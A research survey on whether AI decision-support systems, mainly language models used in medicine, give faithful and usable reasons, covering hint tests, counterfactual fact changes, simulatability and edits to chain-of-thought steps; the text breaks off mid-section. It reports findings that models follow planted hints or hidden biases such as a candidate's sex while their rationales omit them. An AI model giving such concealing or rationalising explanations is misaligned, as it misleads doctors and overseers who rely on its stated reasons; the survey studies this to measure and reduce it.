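# Research directions for faithful and usable explanations from AI decision-support systems

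## What it means for an AI system to state its reasons faithfully

An AI decision-support system gives recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Doctors use these systems to narrow down a diagnosis or choose a treatment, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and lawyers and engineers to check a document or a design. Because the person is responsible for the outcome, he or she is often expected, by law and professional custom, to know what the recommendation is based on. A US bank that refuses a loan must be able to give the customer an understandable reason, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) notes that banks find this harder once they adopt AI. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises health professionals falls outside medical device regulation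 only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. That basis includes the data behind the software, the studies that validated it, and an account of how its logic applied to the particular patient.

The difficult part is explaining the recommendation for a particular patient. Current AI systems will write a paragraph of reasons for almost any recommendation, but that paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation. Even when it does, the reader may misjudge the explanation.

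*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, gives a hypothetical example of a system that advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient with strong vital signs and a localised condition. The doctor asks why. According to Barez, a good explanation would show that the patient's age was the main factor, that age raised the system's estimate of surgical risk through associations learned in training, and that the clinical signs carried less weight. The doctor could then see that the system had given age too much weight for this patient. The example is concrete enough to test definitions against.

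### The kinds of rationale a user meets

Most systems that write out their reasons use a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, the network does many layers of arithmetic. Researchers call the numbers it computes for a particular input its activations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one patient to the next. Whatever led the system to advise against surgery happened in the activations. Anyone with access to the model can print them out, but they have no labels, and a doctor could not read a reason off them.

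The doctor instead gets a rationale, meaning any text that a system gives as its reasons. It may be a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm might write that it needs the third side, apply Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three lengths before answering 30 cm. Each piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, so a chain of thought can help to produce the answer that follows it. But the model's activations may already favour one answer before the first step appears, in which case the steps don't help to produce it.

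Many commercial products show a language model's summary of the chain of thought instead of the chain of thought itself. The summary can mislead by misreporting the chain of thought, or by accurately reporting one that had little to do with the answer.

When a doctor reads the recommendation and then asks "why?", the system gives a post-hoc explanation, a rationale written after the answer is final. This explanation cannot have caused the answer, though it could still describe the cause correctly. Barez worries that current systems respond with a rationalisation, a generic confidence score, or the same conclusion in different words.

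### Four properties that come apart

A recommendation can be correct. The rationale given with it can be plausible, meaning it convinces the reader; faithful, meaning it correctly describes what caused the output; and usable, meaning the reader can act on it, above all to notice when the recommendation is wrong. People tend to infer one of these four properties from another, but none of them guarantees any other. Variations on the surgery case show each property holding without the rest.

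Suppose first that the patient has a clotting disorder that makes an operation unwise. The system correctly advises against surgery, but its rationale is a muddled passage about the patient's postcode. The postcode had no influence on the output, and no doctor would find the rationale believable or helpful.

Now suppose the patient should have the operation, but the system advises against it because of the patient's age. Its rationale instead discusses anaesthetic risk and recovery times, neither of which affected the output. The rationale is plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor who trusts it will accept the mistaken advice.

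The system could give the same wrong advice but explain it with a list of numbered neurons and the connection between them that raised the estimated risk, instead of prose. The list might be perfectly faithful, but Barez uses one like it as an example of a finding that doesn't help a doctor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility. It concerns systems that turn activations into text and then rebuild the activations from that text. Such a system could end up using a private code in which every word stands for some direction in the activations, so that the mapping is exact but no human can read it.

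In the remaining case, a rationale is useful but has none of the other virtues. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that highlights parts of the input as an explanation of its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. In the surgery case, wrong advice would come with a few commas highlighted in the patient's record. The doctor would rightly distrust it, and doctors with this system would make better decisions than doctors without it. Yet the highlighting is unrelated to how the system reached its output.

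Jacovi and Goldberg were mostly concerned with the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the system's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it carries unwarranted legal weight. They concluded, as a strict rule, that researchers should not ask people to rate how faithful an explanation is, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Two further rules were that researchers should not compare explanations with ones that humans wrote, since a human's reasons show what a model ought to have used, and should not treat better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness, as the punctuation example demonstrates.

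Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the system itself, usually through an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, a reasoning step or an activation to test its effect. The simplest kind uses a counterfactual case, a copy of a case with one fact changed. If the rationale names age as the main factor, changing the patient's age to 52 in a copy of the record should change the advice.

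Counterfactual cases can also test simulatability, which is how well a reader of the rationale can predict the system's output on other cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it as one way to evaluate explanations in ordinary language, where no reference answer exists to compare them with. Simulatability depends on both faithfulness and usability. A doctor who has read that age was the main factor should expect the advice to change for the 52-year-old, and will be wrong if the rationale was false or its wording was obscure, so a poor score alone does not show which of the two was the problem.

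Whether a rationale is usable is partly a question for psychology. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to one another and found that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. The doctor's "why?" means "why no surgery, when these findings would normally favour it?", and a list of everything the system considered would not answer that. People expect one or two causes, chosen with their existing beliefs in mind, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Sarah Wiegreffe, who works on explanations from language models, also treats explanation as a problem of communication, and in *Research Statement* reserves the word "useful" for explanations that are both faithful and acceptable to people. That is a sensible goal for designers, but experimenters face a difficulty, because a trial can show that an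 explanation helped without showing that it was true.

### The four criteria for a faithful chain of thought

The phrase "correctly describes what caused the output" doesn't specify how much a description must include or how anyone could show it to be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose latest version dates from November 2026, gives the fullest recent answer. It defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is a simplified causal model whose few parts stand for parts of the computation. In the surgery case, the parts might be the patient's age, the estimated risk and the recommendation, with greater age raising the estimated risk and higher risk making the system less likely to recommend an operation. The abstraction is correct if interventions on the real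 computation have the effects that the simple model predicts. Here, reducing the patient's age as represented in the activations should lower the estimated risk and make the system more likely to recommend surgery. The definition doesn't require a rationale to report every multiplication.

Barez and colleagues then break faithfulness into four criteria.

Causal relevance requires each step of an explanation to affect the model's answer. If negating a step does not change the answer, the step is irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. For example, a sentence about the patient's blood pressure is irrelevant if the model would give the same advice whether the sentence called the pressure normal or dangerously high.

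Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. To illustrate this, Barez and colleagues return to the triangle example. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model may give 32 cm as the answer in its last step without mentioning the hint. The steps look like a derivation, but the hint determined the answer. This criterion overlaps with causal relevance, and Barez and colleagues list cases of this type as violations of both.

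Completeness requires the rationale to disclose every critical cause. A rationale that mentions the patient's heart rate and the site of the disease, which both affected the advice, but leaves out age is incomplete even though each sentence in it is true. A complete rationale may still omit minor causes, so completeness is mostly compatible with Miller's finding that people want one or two causes. But when many causes matter about equally, a short explanation cannot be complete.

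Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or the law. This criterion fits poorly with the other three, and the position paper is inconsistent about it. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" for a faithful chain of thought, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call the four criteria "jointly necessary". In the surgery case, the explanation that exposes the over-weighting of age is an accurate report of bad medical reasoning. If soundness were necessary, that explanation would count as unfaithful, although it is the one the doctor needs.

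Barez and colleagues probably have two goals, an accurate description of the model and a model whose reasoning is good enough for people to learn from. The second goal requires sound reasoning. Their closing definition supports this reading, since it requires a rationale to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but does not require the reasoning to be sound. It therefore seems better to treat faithfulness as causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness, and to judge soundness separately. An unsound step can still be evidence of unfaithfulness. If a chain of thought contains an arithmetic error that should have led to a different answer, but the answer is right, the model did some of the work outside the text.

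Some failures under these criteria are more serious than others. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought that rationalises a hidden hint actively misleading, because it presents a decision process that did not produce the answer. When a model takes an unmentioned shortcut but the written steps also contribute to the answer, they call the text "lossy, not false", and still useful if someone validates it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the computation, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given subset of cases. A hospital would want to know, for example, if a system's rationales were dependable for routine hernia repairs but poor for patients over 70.

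Measuring how faithful an explanation is remains an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, points out that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as on the model.

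Some researchers doubt that doctors need faithful explanations. Barez and colleagues describe one version of this objection, in which a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but the doctor can use it to check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors. The objection has some force for a single decision, because an argument that the doctor can fully verify is good whatever its origin. But the doctor often cannot verify all of it, and cannot tell from a sound textbook argument that the system will treat the next 72-year-old in the same way.

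A related complaint is that people rationalise too, and nobody requires their stated reasons to be faithful. Barez and colleagues answer that in critical fields, people's statements can be cross-examined against other evidence, such as official documents and licensing, while users often accept a chain of thought without any such check. They add that training can push a model to keep its real objective out of the text, and that inspecting a model's activations raises none of the objections that inspecting a person's brain would. The point about cross-examination seems the strongest of these. It supports checking rationales, but it does not show that every rationale must be faithful before anyone may read it.

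### What researchers have proposed

Calls for better explanations are older than today's language models. A manifesto by Longo and colleagues, from the field of explainable AI, sets out 27 open problems in nine categories. The list already includes explaining large language models, but much of the work reviewed concerned models that classify images or score loan applications, with explanations in the form of heat maps or lists of influential inputs. Two of the manifesto's criticisms still apply. Explanations often use terms that suit the developer. For example, a heat map over the pixels of an animal's face tells most people less than the statement that the shape of the whiskers mattered. Researchers also seldom test their explanations on users. The manifesto cites a survey of 127 studies of counterfactual explainers, tools that show which change to an input would alter the output, in which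 only 36 involved any evaluation by people. Longo and colleagues also warn that future systems may rely on concepts that humans cannot grasp, so that their explanations sound reasonable but no longer reflect what the system does.

Barez's agenda of January 2026 is narrower and more ambitious. Its eight research questions start from the doctor's "why?" and cover finding the cause inside the model, explaining it in medical terms, correcting the model permanently, and checking that the correction is safe and lasts. Much of the plan depends on an activation decoder, a model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Barez would judge the explanations by whether and how quickly experts catch planted errors, and by how often they wrongly flag correct advice. The comparison groups would include experts who see no explanation or only a chain of thought.

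The agenda goes further and treats an explanation as having "captured something real" if it lets an expert find an error that was previously invisible. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system is a counterexample, since it would also help experts find errors. Barez includes a separate check for faithfulness, which is to change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes as predicted. Any claim of faithfulness must rest on that check, while the number of errors experts find can measure usefulness.

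The November 2026 position paper by Barez and colleagues concentrates on the chain of thought. They surveyed 1,000 papers to see how researchers use such text, and they propose a programme in three parts. The first is measurement, which means testing the text, for example by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The second is activation-based validation, in which researchers find the activations that correspond to each written step and intervene on them to learn whether the step contributed to the answer. The third is practice, which means norms for reporting such tests whenever someone offers a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues also recommend work on models whose computations are easier to read by design, and on predicting which tasks tend to produce faithful reasoning. Their programme covers readers much less than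 the January agenda does. Wiegreffe's plans partly fill that gap. They include tests of explainable systems in healthcare, finance and education, and the open question of whether explanations of a model's inner mechanism mean anything to lay users.

These proposals address different links in the chain from computation to rationale to reader to decision. Faithfulness concerns the link between computation and rationale. Researchers can test it by changing the facts of the case, the written steps or the activations, and can try to improve it through training and design. The link from rationale to reader depends on putting technical findings into terms an expert can check.

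Testing the last link, from reader to decision, requires trials with people. In these trials, over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. The FDA guidance calls the tendency behind this automation bias and warns that it grows when time is short. False trust is the share of answers a user judged correct that were wrong. Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that a user rejects and replaces with the right answer. In the surgery case, the doctor would recover from the error by overruling the system, and the patient would have the operation. Whoever deploys the system then has to decide which of these results to report alongside its rationales.

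## Testing a rationale by changing the facts of the case

The easiest tests of faithfulness don't require access to a model's activations, so a hospital could run one on a system that it reaches only over the internet. The tester changes something in the input, sees whether the output changes, and checks whether the rationale accounts for the change. The tester can add an artificial cue that nobody would accept as a medical reason, or alter a fact that ought to matter, such as the patient's age.

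### Planting a cue

Suppose a tester asks the model 1,000 medical questions with four options each and records its answers. The tester then asks each question again with a hint added, such as "A senior consultant thinks the answer is C", where C is a wrong option that the model did not choose the first time. The tester keeps only the questions on which the model switched to C, and counts how many of its rationales for C mention the consultant.

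Say that 200 answers move to the hinted option and that 68 of the 200 rationales mention the hint. The mention rate is 34%. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would have moved without any hint. The other options give an estimate of how many. If 60 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, chance accounts for about 30 moves per option. About 30 of the 200 answers would then have reached the hinted option anyway, the hint caused the other 170 moves, and the corrected rate is 68 ÷ 170, or 40%. In general:

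corrected mention rate = M ÷ (A − B ÷ (n − 2))

Here A is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, B the number that moved to any other option, n the number of options per question, and M the number of rationales that mention the hint. The formula assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options and that no rationale mentions the hint after a chance move. The correction matters most for weak hints. If only 50 answers had moved to the hinted option, 30 of them by chance, most of the 50 rationales could have been complete without mentioning the hint.

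A rationale that fails this test has left out something that changed the answer. Passing is less conclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a high mention rate does not guarantee that the other steps in the rationale had any effect, or that the rationale includes every other important cause.

### What hint tests have found

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment they arranged the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it pointed to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

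In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which have had extra training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it.

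*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the broadest follow-up. It tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the newest released in early 2026. Young ran the models 41,832 times in total, using 498 questions from two exam collections. He used the least random setting for generating text, but his formula does not correct for chance. The five kinds of hint that add text to the question changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better.

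Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when a Stanford professor supposedly favoured the answer, and 35.5% when the model was told that it had given this answer itself in an earlier conversation. The two kinds acknowledged less often are also the more likely ones in clinical decision support, because a patient's record will often contain a colleague's opinion or the system's own previous advice. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found a related asymmetry in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

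Young also searched the chain of thought and the user-facing answer separately for words related to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor who sees only the final answer would therefore learn about the hint far less often than one would expect from the headline rates.

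*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), a study of 11 models, reports a much lower figure. In 1,908 ordinary trials, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. But Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one of these, the question was what GDP stands for, and a false tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, and Mehta scored this as a failure to acknowledge it. By the criterion of causal relevance, the model was right to leave the tag out, so the 20.7% figure does not measure faithfulness. Across all of Mehta's main trials, models took the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of these, or 70%. That share overstates faithfulness because it includes trials in which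 the prompt told the model to look for hints.

After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. The model said it had noticed them in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, and Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. This is weak evidence because the question is leading, as Mehta acknowledges, and the reply is itself the kind of post-hoc explanation being tested.

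A hospital could instruct its system to disclose such influences. When Mehta gave models this instruction, the mention rate rose to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions without any hint also counted as reporting one. The scoring may explain part of this, because it looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and so would apparently count a truthful statement that there were no hints. In a separate experiment, the instruction had side effects that are harder to dismiss. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, although Mehta did not match the questions across conditions. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

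The measured rate of acknowledgement depends as much on what counts as a mention as on which model is tested. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure was 82.6% when three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case by whether the answer depended on the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3% and the third 53.9%. Most of these chains of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that many did so only in passing. The ranking of models also changed with the method, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh.

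DeepSeek-R1 appears in all of these studies, and its results differ more than those of many pairs of models.

| Study | Rationales counted | How the study detected a mention | Mention rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Those where the hint changed the answer | Language-model judge | 39% |
| Mehta | All | Keywords | 32% |
| Young | Those where the hint changed the answer | Language-model judge, strict standard | 75% |
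| Young | Those where the hint changed the answer | Set phrases | 92% |
| Young | Those where the hint changed the answer | Set phrases, then three language-model judges | 95% |

Young's hints were also blunter than those of Chen and colleagues, which probably made them easier for the model to mention, and the model may have changed between the studies. A buyer therefore learns little from reading that a system is "75% faithful" without also knowing which hints, counting rule and judge were used.

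Hint tests may also be becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that better models increasingly ignore planted cues, which leaves few changed answers to examine. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hint tests still worked on open-weight models in early 2026, when Young's hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The rates in these studies can't be applied to the strongest systems on sale at the end of 2026, which are newer than any model tested, because the rates vary too much even between similar models.

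### Whether silence about a hint proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into low mention rates. A language model's computation runs through many components at once, and any readable text has to compress it. A rationale that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but correct in everything it reports. On this view, hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

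Zaman and Srivastava first ran a hint test on three small models. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in a metadata tag, or black squares beside the suggested option. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not mention it. They then ran other tests on the chains that left the hint out. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so the chains in those cases had contributed to the answer. They also altered the models' weights to make them unlearn single steps of their reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned, whichever hint and set of questions they used.

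Zaman and Srivastava next tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k such chains mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint and k = 16, this probability approached 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose with k when the hint was the metadata tag or the black squares. They interpret the steep rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete, since extra attempts would not help a model whose text never reflects the hint.

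If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 90%. A model could therefore score 90% on this measure even though someone who reads one rationale would have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. The chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whether the rationales are incomplete or mention the hint occasionally and at random, so a steady rise does not distinguish the two, although Zaman and Srivastava suggest it does.

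Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly, whatever the chain of thought contains, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a chain of thought. Then:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(plain question, original chain)

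indirect effect = p(plain question, chain written after the hint) − p(plain question, original chain)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 20% when given the plain question and its original chain. Adding the hint but keeping the chain raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint and substituting the chain that the model wrote when the hint was present gives 45%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Zaman and Srivastava averaged such differences over many questions. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was positive for every small model and every set of questions, even though these chains never mentioned the professor. For the metadata tag, which reveals the answer, the direct effect tended to be larger. The larger models in a follow-up also mostly showed positive indirect effects, although the metadata tag's indirect effect was negative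 for Qwen-3-32B.

The weak point in these experiments is the language model used to classify whether a chain mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked its labels by hand and found that only 36% of the chains it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and that it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. Some of the chains counted as "silent" therefore mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with the three dots and the unlearned steps on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They report no such check for the repeated-sampling figures, which depend on the same model.

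Barez and colleagues reply to this objection in one sentence of their November 2026 version. They grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. Their completeness criterion is a better reply. A hint that changes the answer by itself is a critical cause on any reading, so a rationale that omits it is incomplete and, for Barez and colleagues, unfaithful to that extent. The indirect effects show that the same rationale can still be causally relevant. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a rationale "unfaithful" when its stated reasons had an effect but it omits their starting point.

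A doctor has reason to care what prompted a system's rationale. Suppose that a colleague's note opposing surgery leads the system to write three sentences about anaesthetic risk, and that those sentences then make it more likely to advise against the operation. The sentences did affect the recommendation, but the doctor will take them for an independent second opinion when they only add arguments to the colleague's view. Failing to mention a decisive hint is therefore a serious defect in a decision-support system, though it does not show that the rest of the rationale is false.

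### Changing a fact that matters

Hints show whether a rationale discloses an improper influence, but doctors more often need to know whether it gives proper weight to the relevant facts. To check this, the tester makes a counterfactual case, for example by changing the patient's age from 72 to 52, and runs both versions many times. If the system advised against surgery in 80% of runs for the older patient and 20% for the younger one, age had a large effect. The tester then counts how often the rationales cite age as a reason.

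Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a score. Their opening example has two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, and never mentioned sex.

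The method uses a second language model to list the facts in a question and to write versions in which one fact is changed or removed. The measured effect of a fact is the average distance between the model's distribution of answers to the original question and its distributions for the altered versions. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The stated effect of a fact is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and stated effects across all the facts in the question. It is 1 when stated effects rise exactly in line with measured effects, and negative when facts with smaller measured effects tend to be cited more often.

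An invented version of the surgery case shows how the score works, with percentage points in place of the divergence.

| Fact | Change in advice when the fact changes | Share of rationales citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 points | 10% |
| Vital signs | 5 points | 90% |
| Site of the disease | 10 points | 80% |

The correlation here is almost exactly −1, but a correlation is unaffected by scale. If the rationales cited age 12% of the time, vital signs 1% and the site 2%, the score would be a perfect 1, although 88% of the rationales would omit the main factor. A tester should therefore publish the two columns along with the score.

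Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, sampling 50 responses to each version. They removed facts instead of altering them, because it is hard to tell how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects, so a doctor relying on them would have checked the wrong facts.

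The pattern of errors can matter more than the score. On a separate set of questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid an actual bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid that mentioning someone's social identity had made the model decline to choose. A hospital might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

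Rationales that fail this test by omitting an influential fact are incomplete. Those that cite a fact that had no effect lack causal relevance, a fault that hint tests cannot detect. Rationales that pass usually mention the right facts, but they may still misdescribe the effect of those facts. For example, a rationale claiming that age counted in favour of surgery would be scored as citing age even if age weighed against it.

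A measured effect of zero can also mislead. If the record mentions a retirement date and a hip replacement, the system may infer that the patient is old even after the tester changes the age field. The tester would then wrongly conclude that age did not matter. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once, but this can make the invented patients medically incoherent.

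### Predicting what the system will do next

Simulatability tests whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the system's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *forward simulation* as predicting the output from an input and an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered case. This is harder because the reader has to work out what the explanation implies for another patient.

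A reader can often guess correctly without any rationale, so the useful quantity is the improvement. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers predict 80% of a system's outputs without the rationale and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. Perfect prediction with the rationale would give 100%, and a negative value would mean that the rationale made readers' predictions less accurate overall.

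Mayne and colleagues computed this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew most of their cases from real records on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and income, and paired cases that differed in at most two facts. In one example, two heart patients differ only in age. The altered case is plausible because both cases in such a pair come from real data. Five other language models, acting as readers, predicted the outputs for 7,000 pairs. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit (6%).

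These results are the best evidence that models' explanations of themselves contain real information, but they don't show how much of it depends on access to the model being explained. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so around nine-tenths of the benefit remained. Models with similar training may weigh cases similarly, or any sensible account of the case may help a reader guess the model's answers. The remaining difference was statistically significant in all five families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack.

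Averages also hide the explanations that led all five readers to the wrong prediction. These made up roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, and mostly 6% to 9% for the newest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. In the breast cancer cases, explanations misled readers most often when the second patient differed from the first in whether she had received radiation therapy. A difference in tumour grade, which influenced the models' answers most, did not make explanations any more likely to mislead.

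The gain can be low even when the rationale is good. Some systems answer inconsistently, which limits how well any reader can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a perfect reader could have reached a gain of only about 78% for one of the models. The gain can also be low because a system is easy to predict without a rationale. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to behave as its explanations described raised the accuracy of readers who saw no explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%, which reduced the measured gain.

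Language models are a doubtful substitute for human readers, too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of simple text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a model that always chose the correct category would score 50%. Models given no explanations or examples scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they did the task themselves and made many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed little. The team also tried replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but then the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed which category each label stood for.

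The subtraction in Mayne and colleagues' formula guards against the first of these problems, since a reader who can solve the case alone will do so with or without the rationale. But it also makes the gain depend on the reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations of yes-or-no answers to general-knowledge questions improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Explanations also improved the predictions of people, who saw a "robot" answer one question and had to predict its answer to a related one. The result with people supports the general finding, but general-knowledge questions are very different from the clinical recommendations a consultant has to judge.

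Passing a simulatability test shows that readers can use the rationale to predict the system's behavior on similar cases, but not that the rationale names the true cause. If a system relies on age but its rationales mention frailty, readers will predict well as long as the older patients are also the frail ones. Good predictions also do not show whether the written steps helped produce the answers. In Hong and Roth's comparison of two kinds of rationale, the stronger language model gained 14.9 points from chains of thought and 15.6 from post-hoc explanations, which cannot have helped produce the answers. To find out whether the steps had any effect, a tester has to change them.

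## Testing a rationale by changing its steps

Suppose the chain of thought in the surgery case has four steps: the patient is 72, people of that age face more risk under anaesthesia, the vital signs are strong, and the extra risk outweighs the benefit. A tester can delete the second step, negate it or put an error into it, and then have the model answer again from the altered text. If the advice stays the same after every change, the second step fails the criterion of causal relevance, and a doctor who checks it is checking something that had no influence on the advice.

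The test works only on a chain of thought, since editing a post-hoc explanation can't change an answer that came before it. It also requires more access than the hint tests, because the model has to continue from an edited chain of thought. Products that show only a summary of the reasoning don't allow this.

### Cutting the reasoning short and corrupting it

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that most later work adapts. The study used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and generated 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

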